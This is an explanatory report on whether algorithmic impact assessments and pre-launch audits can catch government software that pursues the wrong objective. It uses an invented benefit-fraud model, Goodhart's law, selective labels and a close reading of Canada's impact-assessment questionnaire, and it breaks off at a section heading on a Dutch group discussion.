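# Can impact assessments detect wrong objectives in government automation before launch?

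## What a misaligned objective is and what an impact assessment does

Governments use software to help decide who qualifies for a benefit and which claims an investigator should open. An algorithmic impact assessment is a structured inquiry, usually a questionnaire or a guided discussion, into how such a system is likely to affect people. Officials normally carry it out before launch. In a pre-deployment audit, someone examines the system's code, data and outputs before it affects a real decision. Both practices grew out of worries about discrimination, privacy and due process. A narrower question is whether they also detect a system that works exactly as its makers intended but pursues the wrong objective.

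### Goal, target, proxy and decision rule

The goal is what a public programme exists to achieve, such as paying everyone what the law entitles them to. Software cannot work on such a goal directly, so developers give it a target, a measurable quantity to predict, maximise or enforce. Where the goal is hard to measure, the target is a proxy, a quantity that stands in for it. Police forces use arrests as a proxy for crime because nobody can observe all crime. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) lists milder cases, such as graduation as a proxy for academic success and hospital readmission as a proxy for quality of care. A decision rule then turns the target into action, for instance "investigate the thousand applications with the highest scores".

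The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* distinguishes software that applies a written policy, software that imitates officials' past decisions, and software that learns a rule from data by predicting a chosen outcome. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) calls the last kind "predictive optimization" when it uses machine learning to predict people's futures and make decisions about them. In predictive optimization, the choice of target, meaning the outcome to predict, determines almost all of the policy. Officials who once debated how much weight to give hardship or family size now debate only the target, and the software finds the weights that predict it best. According to the chapter, officials usually choose a target for which data are already available.

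A misaligned objective is a target or decision rule whose pursuit departs from the goal, even when the software works as built. Researchers use several terms for much the same thing, including "target-construct mismatch" (Wang and colleagues) and "target misalignment" (*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, 2022). Wang and colleagues point out that, besides measurement problems, a mismatch can arise because an agency wants something the public does not (more speeding tickets, where the public wants safer roads), because nobody has stated the goal precisely, or because the goal has more parts than one number can capture. They also concede that some mismatch is nearly always present. The mismatch matters if it changes who gets investigated, paid or refused.

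Hand-written rules can go wrong in this way too. The chapter describes a system that assessed sick people for a state-provided caregiver. One field was for foot problems, and an assessor entered "none" for a person whose foot had been amputated. The entry was accurate, but it counted against the person even though they plainly needed care.

### An invented benefit office

Suppose a benefit office wants to stop fraud. It receives 10,000 applications, of which 1,500 contain an error. Of those errors, 300 are fraud and 1,200 are honest mistakes. The office's developers train a model on past files to predict whether an investigation recorded an error, because the files include that information but do not reliably record intent. The model flags 1,000 applications. Experienced caseworkers, working separately, also flag 1,000. Investigators then establish what happened in every flagged case.

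| Who chose the 1,000 cases | Errors found | Fraud | Honest mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 700 | 120 | 580 |
| Caseworkers | 400 | 160 | 240 |
| Random draw (expected) | 150 | 30 | 120 |

The model is better than the caseworkers at finding errors but worse at finding fraud, which is the actual goal. Seventy per cent of its flags turn up an error, against 40 per cent of theirs, but it catches only 40 per cent of the fraud, while they catch 53 per cent. The model is working as designed, but its objective gives equal credit for finding fraud and honest mistakes. Honest mistakes are four times as common, and people who misreport irregular wages are presumably easier to predict than people who try to look ordinary. A comparison with a random draw would also reassure a hurried reviewer, because the model finds four times as much fraud as chance would. A reviewer would see the problem only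 by counting fraud separately and comparing the result with what the office could already catch.

The same model would be the right tool for a different goal. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews in SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, using models that predict whether the benefit paid differs from the correct amount by more than a tolerance, $56 in fiscal year 2024. The goal is to reduce payment errors, so what the models predict matches the goal. A reviewer needs a statement of the goal to detect misalignment, because the code and accuracy figures alone cannot reveal it. That statement must come from the law or the policy, not from the developers' description of what they built.

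The invented office has a real counterpart in Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) reports that a DWP algorithm for flagging fraudulent claims used as its proxy whether a claim contained an inaccuracy, which includes both fraud and unintentional error. The public record of one such model, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, gives its purpose as fraud prevention. (An advance is money that a new claimant can ask for before the first regular payment.) The official estimate in DWP's fairness assessment also combines fraud and error, putting the total between £0 and £60 million on £0.8 billion of advances in 2024 to 2025. This doesn't prove that the department's model finds less fraud than its staff would, but a high rate of "errors found" could not show whether it does.

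### Bad data, coding errors and unequal error rates

Reviewers can mistake a misaligned objective for other faults, and the remedies differ.

Data are bad when the records are wrong or do not resemble the cases the system will handle. Wang and colleagues cite the Ohio Risk Assessment System, which its developers built and validated on a small sample of Ohio defendants and which courts now use across the United States. Better records can fix that kind of fault, but *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) states that more data will not fix a poor target variable. Ten times as many files would make the invented model better at finding honest mistakes. Bad data and a wrong target are sometimes hard to separate, since arrest records are both an incomplete record of crime and a record of something else. A workable test is to imagine perfect records of the target and ask whether the problem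 would remain. If it would, the fault is in the objective rather than the data.

A coding error makes software depart from what its makers specified. The worst known British example is the Post Office's accounting software, whose flaws led to hundreds of postmasters being convicted of theft or fraud over some twenty years. A tester who has the specification can in principle find a bug by comparing it with the output, but this won't reveal a misaligned objective, because the output matches the specification. The chapter also describes an intermediate case, in which the written policy is vague and a programmer fills the gap with their own judgement. If the program then does what the programmer meant, the fault is in the decision rule and debugging will not expose it.

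Auditors look for unequal error rates more than any other fault. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes an internal assessment in which the department found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Such disparities matter, but removing them does not change the model's target. Suppose the invented office splits its applicants into two age groups of 5,000, each with 750 errors, and the model flags 500 people and finds 350 errors in each group. The office could report perfect parity while still catching 120 frauds instead of 160.

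This is because the common fairness measures treat the target as the truth. Separation requires equal error rates across groups among people with the same recorded outcome, and sufficiency requires that the same score mean the same recorded outcome in every group. When the target is itself the source of the discrimination, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* calls such criteria meaningless or downright misleading. According to Coston, developers commonly respond to a disparity by retraining the model under a fairness constraint, but doubt about what the model predicts should lead them to reconsider how they formulated the problem, and perhaps whether the task suits prediction at all. Sometimes a wrong target does produce a visible disparity, as when a health-care algorithm predicted costs instead of need and underestimated the needs of Black patients.

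That case also shows that an objection to a target may actually be an objection to the goal behind it. The usual account is that the developers chose a poor proxy for need. But according to the chapter, the health system may have wanted to lower costs. If so, the target served the goal well, and the objection is to the goal.

### The checks before launch

Five kinds of check can come before a full launch. They differ in who does them and how much of the system must already exist.

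| Check | Who carries it out | When | What they examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Officials of the department that builds or buys the system | Design or purchase, with updates before launch | Written answers about purpose, data and people affected |
| Guided discussion | Policy staff, lawyers and data scientists, sometimes with affected people, led by a chair | Design, while the main choices are still open | The reasons for the system and the rights at stake |
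| Back-test | Developers or the department's analysts | Once a working model exists | Outputs on past cases, against recorded outcomes |
| Outside audit | Auditors, regulators or researchers independent of the team | Once a working system exists | Code, data and outputs, sometimes the organisation around them |
| Live pilot | The department, preferably with independent evaluators | After building, before the decision on full launch | Results on a limited number of real cases |

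The questionnaire and the discussion don't need a working system, so they can take place while the target is still easy to change, but participants have only descriptions to go on. If the form at the invented office asks for the system's purpose and the answer is "to prevent fraud", the system will seem fine until somebody also asks what label the model was trained to predict.

A back-test replaces description with numbers, but the numbers depend on which recorded outcome the analyst picks. The invented model beats the caseworkers by 700 to 400 when tested against recorded errors, but loses by 120 to 160 when tested against proven fraud. The fraud test is possible only if earlier investigators recorded intent, which is hard to establish. Coston warns that evaluating a model against the same proxy used in training can lead to the approval of a model that is accurate on the proxy but invalid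 for the purpose.

Outside audits have mostly come after deployment. *Examining the Black Box*, a 2020 report from Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, distinguishes the bias audit, which tests one hypothesis about a system's inputs and outputs, from the regulatory inspection, which broadly reviews compliance with rules or norms. It places both after deployment, though an agency could commission either one earlier. A bias audit needs a hypothesis, however, so an auditor who tests for gender disparities will report only on those.

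Only the live pilot measures the effects of acting on the system's output. A good prediction can still lead to a poor decision. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly marks a student as likely to drop out, but the reason is that the student is moving to another city, so extra tutoring won't help. According to the chapter, accurate crime forecasts may lead to more arrests without reducing crime, and estimating the deterrent effect of police work requires an experiment. Pilots are slow when the outcome takes years to appear, and they put real people under investigation. They count as a check before launch only if officials wait for the results before deciding on full launch.

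### From environmental statements to Canada's directive

The impact assessment came to software from environmental law. The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to evaluate how a proposed action would affect the human environment and to publish an environmental impact statement, a procedure with a mixed record. Assessments for privacy, data protection and human rights followed. In April 2018 the AI Now Institute, a US research institute, proposed a version for public agencies in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018). The proposal had five parts: a self-assessment by the agency, a process for review by outside researchers, public notice before the agency acquires the system, a period for public comment, and a way for affected people to challenge an inadequate assessment or a harmful use.

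Under the plan, the public would see the agency's disclosures before anyone signed a contract, while objections could still change the terms or stop the purchase. Outside researchers would get access mostly once the system was running, for example within six months, although they could use the comment period to argue for earlier access. Reisman and colleagues wanted the self-assessment to cover "fairness, justice, bias, or other concerns", and wanted agencies to disclose a system's purpose and explain why it would benefit the communities concerned. A careful agency could include a comparison of target and goal under those last two requirements, but the five elements do not explicitly require one.

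Canada adopted the idea in its 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which came into force in April 2020, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute. The directive turned the assessment into an online questionnaire that scores a system's risk and sets further duties according to the score. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* calls this a "checklist-style version". Governments adopted the 2018 plan without much of its public side. *Algorithmic accountability for the public sector* (2021), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute and Open Government Partnership, surveyed more than 40 policies from over 20 national and local governments. It found that agencies used most such assessments for internal self-assessment, often without publishing them, and had not substantively engaged affected communities.

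### What counts as detection

An assessment or audit detects a misaligned objective when someone points out the fault before launch, for the right reason, and someone with authority over the system acts on it.

To name a misaligned objective, an analyst has to describe the specific mismatch. An analyst at the invented office would have to say that the model predicts recorded errors, that the office wants to stop fraud, and that the difference will send investigators to the wrong people. Writing that the model "may reflect limitations in the data" is not enough, because that is true of every model and identifies no particular problem. Reviewers also have to be selective in their objections. Since nearly every proxy is imperfect, a reviewer who objected to all of them would never miss a misaligned objective, but the reviews would be useless.

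It matters that a system is dropped for the right reason, because it may return in a revised version. Suppose the office drops its model after the privacy officer objects to the use of bank records. This doesn't make the office worse at finding fraud, but nobody has learnt anything about the model's target, and a second version without the bank records would have the same target.

The office might act by choosing a new target, keeping the model for correcting honest mistakes while caseworkers go on looking for fraud, or stopping the project. It might also decide openly that accurate payment is now the goal, if whoever decides has the power to set the goal. The office has not acted if it only files the analyst's memo and launches on schedule.

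Agencies do not always act on the problems a review finds. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) reports that Chile's social development ministry used risk scores to decide when to intervene to protect children. An independent external audit found that the system relied on variables tied to poverty rather than safety, which led to too much intervention in poor neighbourhoods. The ministry rejected the results. Reisman and colleagues had warned that, without oversight, an assessment could become a box for agencies to tick. In 2020, the Ada Lovelace Institute listed the duty to follow up on findings among the open questions.

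Identifying a wrong target and acting on it also leave different kinds of evidence. Whether reviewers identify the problem depends largely on what they know and what they are asked, which a researcher can test with volunteers and a sample system. Whether an agency then acts depends on who holds the budget, how much has already been spent and whether anyone outside the agency can force it to respond. Records of cancelled projects offer some evidence of whether agencies act, but they often leave the reason for the cancellation unclear.

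## What theory says can be seen before launch

Reviewers can detect a mismatch between a system's target and the government's goal before launch only if some sign of it already exists. Some mismatches are visible in a one-page description of the system, while others show no sign until officials have acted on its output for months. Social scientists, statisticians and economists have worked out which signs to expect, and therefore the most that even a careful impact assessment could find.

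### Construct validity

Social scientists often measure things they cannot observe directly, such as teacher effectiveness or the risk that someone will reoffend. They call these things constructs, and a measure has construct validity to the degree that it captures its construct. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) apply this idea to algorithms and argue that developers tend to treat a construct and its measure as the same thing, which makes a mismatch between the two hard to anticipate.

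Jacobs and Wallach begin with reliability, meaning that similar inputs should give similar outputs. Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages paid in a one-month window that started when the person claimed. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit. They point out that the developers could have checked whether measured income stayed the same whichever day the window began, a test that would have needed only a few invented pay dates.

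Validity is harder to establish. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects, and a reviewer can ask a question about a target based on each one.

| Aspect | Question about the target | Example in Jacobs and Wallach |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the measurements look plausible? | A respected teacher scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next |
| Content | Does it cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Arrests include false arrests and miss crimes that led to no arrest |
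| Convergent | Does it agree with validated measures of the same construct? | A teacher scored badly despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents |
| Discriminant | Does it also pick up something else? | Predicted health-care costs reflected race in a way that contradicted known differences in health |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts left out of the model? | Black and white patients with equal predicted costs were not equally healthy |
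| Hypothesis | Does it support what researchers expect of the construct? | Income, as a stand-in for social status, misclassifies wealthy students with low incomes |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Teachers judged by test scores "teach to the test" |

A reviewer can answer the content question by reading. Answering the convergent, discriminant and predictive questions usually requires data, though not always much. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) describes a predictive test as simply checking whether the proposed target predicts other related outcomes. Most evidence about consequences becomes available only after somebody uses the system.

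The convergent question can mislead. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools built on arrests, and Jacobs and Wallach warn that such agreement gives a false sense of security. They also stress that validity is a matter of degree, so an agency cannot determine from a test result alone how much mismatch to accept. The harm in their cases was already known. They make a good argument that developers could have anticipated it, but hindsight makes the right question easier to pick.

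### Goodhart's law

A measure that works well while nobody relies on it may stop working once officials use it to make decisions. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone tries to use them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four forms of the effect:

- Regressional: choosing cases by an imperfect proxy also selects for the proxy's errors.
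- Extremal: selection pushes the proxy to values where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. A wind gauge, for example, may read too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for.
- Causal: the decision-maker's own action breaks the relationship. Someone who uses a wind-speed model to site many windmills in one area may slow the wind there.
- Adversarial: other people pursue their own aims and undermine the proxy. In a story from colonial India, which may be legend, the British paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

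The regressional form is simple to calculate. Let G be the true value of a case to the programme, for instance how badly a household needs a home-repair grant. The office sees only a proxy score Y = G + N, where N is noise. Suppose that G and N are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The calculation gives the need the office should expect behind a score of y, written E[G | Y = y].

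Write G as a multiple of the score plus a remainder, G = bY + R, and choose b so that R is uncorrelated with Y. That requires

b = cov(G, Y) / var(Y) = var(G) / (var(G) + var(N)).

The covariance equals var(G) because the noise is independent of the need. Since all the variables are jointly normal, a remainder that is uncorrelated with the score is also independent of it. Knowing the score therefore tells the office nothing about R, whose average is zero, and

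E[G | Y = y] = y × var(G) / (var(G) + var(N)).

When the variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so a household that scores 10 has an expected need of 5, and half the apparent gain is noise.

A back-test scored on the proxy does not show this loss. If need and noise each have a variance of 1 and the office funds the tenth of households with the highest scores, their average score is about 2.48 and their average need about 1.24. The back-test gives 2.48, and would give the same number if the score contained no noise or nothing but noise, as long as the scores had the same overall spread. The office still does better with this score than with a random draw, which would give an average need of zero. Even a perfect measure of need would give only about 1.75. Regressional error alone makes a programme look better than it is, but does not make the proxy useless.

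*Embedded Agency* (2019), a theoretical paper on AI systems that are part of the world they act in, calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to overcome, because Bayes' rule gives the correction. In the grant example, the office would multiply each score by b. But to find b, it needs measurements of some households' actual need. If the noise is greater for one group of applicants than another, the correction also changes who gets a grant.

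The result depends on the shape of the noise. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed noise produces only a weak effect. If extreme errors are common enough (if the noise has a power-law tail thicker than that of the goal), proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the highest scores. An office that acts only on the top scores could therefore find good average agreement across all its past cases and still choose badly. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the noise is independent of the goal. Official records often violate that assumption. For instance, the gap between arrests and crime depends on where police patrol, and police patrol where they expect crime.

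### Outcomes that nobody recorded

A back-test needs recorded outcomes, and earlier official decisions determine which outcomes are recorded. The 2017 paper *The Selective Labels Problem* explains that a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases that person. *Beyond Ads* (Henderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a tax authority, which finds out how much a taxpayer owes only by auditing them. Statisticians call these outcomes selective labels.

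In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) uses a microlending company he once advised to show which comparisons remain possible. When the model would refuse a loan that an officer granted, the repayment record shows who was right. There is no such record for a loan that the model would grant but the officer refused, because the loan was never made.

The same reasoning can be used to calculate the uncertainty in a bail decision. Suppose judges detain 300 of 1,000 defendants, and an algorithm would release 120 of those 300. The records don't show how many of the 120 would have offended if released. If wrongly detaining someone and wrongly releasing someone count equally, the algorithm could make anywhere from 120 more mistakes than the judges (if all would have offended) to 120 fewer (if none would have) on these cases alone. More records of the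 same kind would not narrow that range. An analyst also can't safely infer the missing outcomes from similar defendants who were released, because judges may have acted on information that was never recorded.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a trial that randomised whether a judge saw an algorithm's recommendation, while the judge always made the decision. The trial data are enough to estimate the difference in accuracy between judges with and without the recommendation, despite the missing outcomes. They give only a range for the accuracy of an algorithm deciding alone, though D'Amour explains that combining the two halves of the trial narrows the range.

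Sometimes whole groups of people are missing from the records. Wang and colleagues note that the developers of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a US child-welfare model, trained it partly on records of public services. Families who pay privately for therapy leave no such records. A reviewer can spot this gap in a list of the data sources, without running the model.

### Omitted payoffs and changed behaviour

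A target can also be sound but incomplete, leaving out other things the decision-maker cares about. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) raise this problem of omitted payoffs in their study of bail, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. Under US law, judges are supposed to base the decision on what a defendant would do if released, but a judge may also care about racial inequity, or about violent crime more than other crime. An algorithm that predicts only one outcome ignores these other concerns. In their simulation, following the algorithm would cut crime by up to 24.8 per cent with no more people in jail, or cut the jail population by 42.0 per cent with no more crime.

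They then checked the other payoffs. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and African-Americans and Hispanics could make up a smaller share of those in jail. This is good evidence that the headline gain doesn't come at the expense of those aims. But analysts can check only aims that somebody has named and that the records cover. For example, a judge may want to keep a parent at home with young children, and the data may not record that aim.

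Predictions also change what people do. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that setting a higher bail amount because a model predicts reoffending can itself make reoffending more likely. If the person is then arrested, an accuracy test would count the prediction as correct. By contrast, deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast, because umbrellas do not affect the rain. Wang and colleagues report finding no policy problems of this kind, although Kleinberg and co-authors had argued in an earlier paper that there are many.

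Officials may follow a score, ignore it or follow it selectively. For this reason, *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) concludes that accuracy on a benchmark gives little assurance of better outcomes once people use the predictions. The people being scored may also adapt. For example, the COMPAS questionnaire asks defendants whether they agree that some people must be "treated roughly or beaten up", and defendants can easily guess which answer is safer.

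### The earliest check that could reveal each fault

This table ranks faults by the earliest check that could reveal them. The ranking is an inference from the arguments in these works. None of them ranks faults this way, and no experiment has confirmed the ranking.

| Earliest check | Faults it could reveal | What reviewers need |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the stated purpose | A target that differs in kind from the goal, such as arrests for crime; an obvious aim left out | The goal as law or policy states it, and the exact definition of the target |
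| Back-test | An inconsistent rule, such as Universal Credit's income window; the size of the gap between proxy and goal; harm to a second aim that someone has named | Test cases, and a sample in which someone measured the goal itself |
| Live pilot | Errors in cases that past officials never examined; decisions that alter the outcome; officials who misuse or ignore the score | Random assignment, a measure of the goal, and time for outcomes to appear |
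| Use at scale | Widespread gaming; scores beyond the range seen in testing; decisions that distort next year's data | Continued measurement of the goal by some route the system does not influence |

Revealing a fault here means showing that this particular system has it. Reviewers can often foresee a fault much earlier. One proposed formula for allocating donor kidneys would have ranked patients by how many years they were likely to live after a transplant. According to Wang and colleagues, it would have weakened patients' incentive to look after their kidneys, since those whose kidneys failed younger had a better chance of a transplant. That was one reason the proposal failed, and nobody had to run a pilot to see the problem. The objection worked because it specified who would behave differently and why.

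The ranking also assumes that reviewers measure the right thing at each stage. If the benefit office in the earlier example ran a live pilot and counted the errors it found, it would repeat the mistake of its back-test at greater expense. Randomisation would fill in missing outcomes, but the office would still be counting errors instead of fraud.

*Embedded Agency* gives a reason to expect the last row to stay difficult. In an extremal effect, behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up, so results from ordinary cases give little warning. A pilot that investigates the top 1,000 scores in one city may reveal little about a national programme that investigates the top 100,000, or one that searches for even more extreme scores.

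### Whose goal counts

Every check in the table compares the system with a goal, but people often disagree about the goal or haven't stated it precisely. Jacobs and Wallach call constructs such as fairness "essentially contested" because people understand them in conflicting ways. They distinguish disputes over how to measure an agreed idea, which they treat as technical, from disputes over which idea to measure, which they treat as disputes about values. They argue that putting a dispute about values into mathematics hides it from the people most affected. An impact assessment cannot resolve such a dispute by testing, but it can require officials to write down whose understanding they have adopted.

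Much of the choice of objective may happen before any assessor arrives. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) draws on six months of observing a corporate data science team as it turned loose aims into problems a model could solve. It concludes that whether people consider a project fair often depends as much on how the team formulates the problem as on the resulting model. It also describes why teams choose some formulations even when others look better on ethical grounds. A study of a company cannot show how officials behave, but it suggests that assessors should ask which other targets the team considered and why it dropped them, because the final specification contains only the chosen target.

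Wang and colleagues go further and put the burden of proof on the developer. They examined eight prominent systems that use machine learning to predict people's futures, and checked each for seven flaws, including a mismatch between target and goal, poor accuracy, and gaming. They found at least partial evidence of every flaw in every system. They therefore argue that such systems are illegitimate by default, and they offer 27 questions that a developer should have to answer before deployment. In the version published in 2024, they instead write that these systems "fail on their own terms". An assessor can test that claim against what the developers promised, but judging whether a system is "illegitimate" also requires a view about the proper use of power.

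The evidence is uneven, and for a life-insurance tool all seven entries are partial or circumstantial. The authors also chose the eight systems because they were consequential, so they are not a random sample of government software. Nearly every proxy is imperfect, so finding a mismatch does not distinguish a bad system from a tolerable one. The authors' questions are more useful to an assessor than their default verdict because the answers can differ from case to case.

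### The comparison with human decisions

Defenders of prediction reply that a flawed algorithm should be compared with the officials it would assist or replace, who are also flawed. Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation supports them, and so do Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), who studied bail judges free to override an algorithm. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues describe an economic model in which, under certain conditions, algorithms reduce discrimination compared with humans making every decision. They present this result as a baseline, so that anyone who expects the opposite has to say which assumption fails.

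Other results are less favourable. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that an algorithm's recommendations did not make judges' decisions to impose cash bail more accurate. The simulation estimated what would happen if the algorithm's ranking determined who went to jail, so this finding doesn't contradict it, but an agency cannot assume that giving judges the score will produce the simulated gain. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which people with little or no criminal-justice expertise predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. In the same study, a simple formula with two inputs nearly matched COMPAS, which had access to 137. In Angelova and colleagues' study, the remaining ten per cent of judges were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm when they overrode it, and a comparison of averages hides what those judges know.

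The comparison with humans is fair when both sides have the same goal and the records measure it. Otherwise, it assumes the answer to the question in dispute. If a judge gives more weight to violence than to missed court dates, a score that counts both equally will treat some of the judge's deliberate choices as mistakes. Even basic records need careful interpretation. *Triage Score* (2026), which analyses a randomised trial of a pretrial risk tool in Utah, points out that a defendant may stay in jail because of immigration proceedings or a need for detoxification, even if the judge ordered release on the current charge.

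Wang and colleagues accept part of the reply, allowing that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would either leave its problems in place or cause serious harm elsewhere. The two sides still disagree about who must produce the comparison and whether it should use the outcome recorded in the files or the goal set in the law. An assessor can satisfy both by requiring the agency to compare its system with current practice on a direct measure of that goal.

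### Before adoption or after

Henderson and colleagues describe a disagreement among researchers over whether impact assessments should come before or after an agency adopts a system. Some argue for assessing first, because adopting a system without close scrutiny may cause avoidable harm. Others argue that nobody has enough information at the time of adoption, so assessors have to predict consequences that they could measure later.

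The ranking of faults suggests that each camp is right about different faults. If the target plainly differs from the goal, waiting for data on real decisions gains nothing, and by the time the data arrive, people have been wrongly investigated or refused. But reviewers can only guess before launch how large the effects of gaming and feedback will be.

Henderson and colleagues propose a middle way, modelled on clinical trials that shift patients away from a treatment as evidence against it builds up. An agency would introduce the system in steps and choose some of the cases it acts on partly at random. A tax authority, for example, could aim most of its audits at high scores and spread the rest across all taxpayers. The random audits would provide outcomes missing from the old records, and the authority could expand, change or stop the system as results came in.

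However, such a system learns from a reward, which someone has to choose before the first round. Henderson and colleagues give the example of the money an audit recovers. If the law aims for everyone to pay the correct tax, including people who have overpaid, a system rewarded for money recovered will get better at the wrong task with each round. Random audits would expose this only if the auditors also recorded overpayments and someone compared them with the money recovered.

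## What the assessment forms ask about the objective

To catch a misaligned objective, a reviewer needs the goal and the target in writing, an explanation of how they differ, and evidence that pursuing the target serves the goal. The official forms show which of these an assessor has to supply, but not what assessors find. A good assessor may raise a problem that no question mentions, and a hurried one may complete the form without noticing any problems. But officials with a launch date tend to answer only the questions in front of them, so they are less likely to examine the target if no question covers it.

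### How Canada scores a system

The Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires Canadian federal departments to complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (the Canadian AIA). The Treasury Board is the cabinet committee that sets administrative rules for the federal government. According to the Government of Canada (2025), the directive covers all software and statistical models that make administrative decisions about clients or help officials make them. It therefore applies to hand-written rules as well as trained models.

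The May 2026 edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions that raise a risk score and 41 that raise a separate mitigation score. An earlier Secretariat edition had 51 and 34. According to its introduction, an older online version, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, had around 80 questions and an estimated completion time of at least 35 minutes.

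| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| All risk questions | 65 | 169 |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| All mitigation questions | 41 | 77 |

The tool adds up the risk points to get a raw score. If the mitigation score is at least 80 per cent of its maximum (62 or more of the 77 points), the tool deducts 15 per cent from the raw score. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level: Level I up to 25 per cent, Level II from 26 to 50, Level III from 51 to 75 and Level IV above that.

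Suppose the invented benefit office, whose model predicts recorded errors when the goal is to stop fraud, has a raw score of 90. That is 53 per cent of 169, or Level III, "high impact". The office then reports enough safeguards, such as audit trails, a privacy assessment and an appeal process, to earn 62 mitigation points. Its score falls to 90 × 0.85 = 76.5, which is 45 per cent, or Level II, "moderate impact", even though the model still predicts recorded errors. The same deduction would move any raw score from 87 to 99 from Level III to Level II. An office with 61 mitigation points would get no deduction.

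Some of the directive's requirements, including the type of peer review and the extent of human involvement in decisions, become stricter as the level rises. A system with a lower level can therefore receive a lighter review even if nobody has examined its target.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also states that carrying out the required measures does not change a project's level, which seems to contradict the 15 per cent deduction. The order of events probably explains this. A department earns the deduction for safeguards it reports in the questionnaire, and the resulting level determines which measures the directive requires. Carrying out those measures does not change the level until the department completes a new assessment. At the design stage, many of the mitigation questions begin "Will you", so a department can presumably earn the deduction for safeguards it has only planned.

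A team that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This rule is strict for the mitigation questions, since the team gets no credit for a safeguard it can't vouch for, but lenient for the risk questions. One risk question asks how serious it would be if the system wrongly included or overlooked people, and an office that has never looked into this would have to answer "little to no impact". A few questions, such as whether the training data represent the clients, instead offer "unsure" as an answer and ask for an explanation.

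Departments should complete the questionnaire at the beginning of the design phase and again before the system goes into production, to confirm that the results reflect what they built. They publish the second version. Both rounds would be good times to ask about the target, because in the first the team can still change it easily, and by the second the developers know exactly what they trained the finished model to predict.

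### What the Canadian questions cover

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the tool's wording as of spring 2025. It has 125 numbered questions, not counting follow-ups, and some only collect details such as the respondent's name. None asks what quantity the system predicts, maximises or enforces, or whether that quantity matches the programme's purpose. At least ten ask about bias, protected characteristics or the system's effects on particular groups.

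Several questions come close, however. The invented office could answer them truthfully without revealing the problem:

| Question | A truthful answer | What the answer leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Project description (1.13) | A system to help prevent benefit fraud | What the model predicts |
| Expected change against programme indicators (2.10) | Investigators will find an error in 70 per cent of cases instead of 40 | How many of the errors are fraud |
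| The model and the reason for choosing it (6.5) | A statistical model, the most accurate of those tested | What it is accurate at predicting |
| The output and how to interpret it (8.6) | A score; staff investigate the highest | What a high score means |
| Whether the system's rules are directly relevant to the decision (12.15) | Yes | Everything else |

Officials are most likely to name the target when answering Question 8.6, which asks for any information needed to interpret the output. A careful official would write that the score estimates how likely an investigation is to record an error. But nothing then directs the official back to the project description, which gave the aim as preventing fraud.

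The questions about programme indicators come closest to asking for evidence. The department must state its current indicators or performance targets, how it performs against them, and how it expects the system to change that performance. If one indicator were the amount of fraud prevented, the department would have to forecast that amount and might discover that it had only ever counted errors. But a forecast of the number of errors found, or of how quickly staff clear the backlog, would make the wrong objective look right.

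One question does use the word "proxies", but it is about the model's inputs. It covers whether any variable used in the system's decisions could stand in for a protected characteristic, as a postcode can for ethnicity. A team could remove every such variable and still train the model on recorded errors.

The form covers hand-written rules somewhat better, because it asks whether all key decision points in the system's logic are linked to the relevant legislation, policy or procedure. Someone tracing Universal Credit's one-month income window back to the law would at least have had to find a legal source for it. But a rule can have a sound legal source and still work against the programme's purpose. A trained model may also have no separate decision points to trace.

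The score would not reveal a wrong objective either. If the hypothetical office built one model trained on recorded errors and another trained on proven fraud, it could tick the same boxes for both. The two models would then get the same score, even though only one was trained for the office's goal.

### The Dutch group discussion

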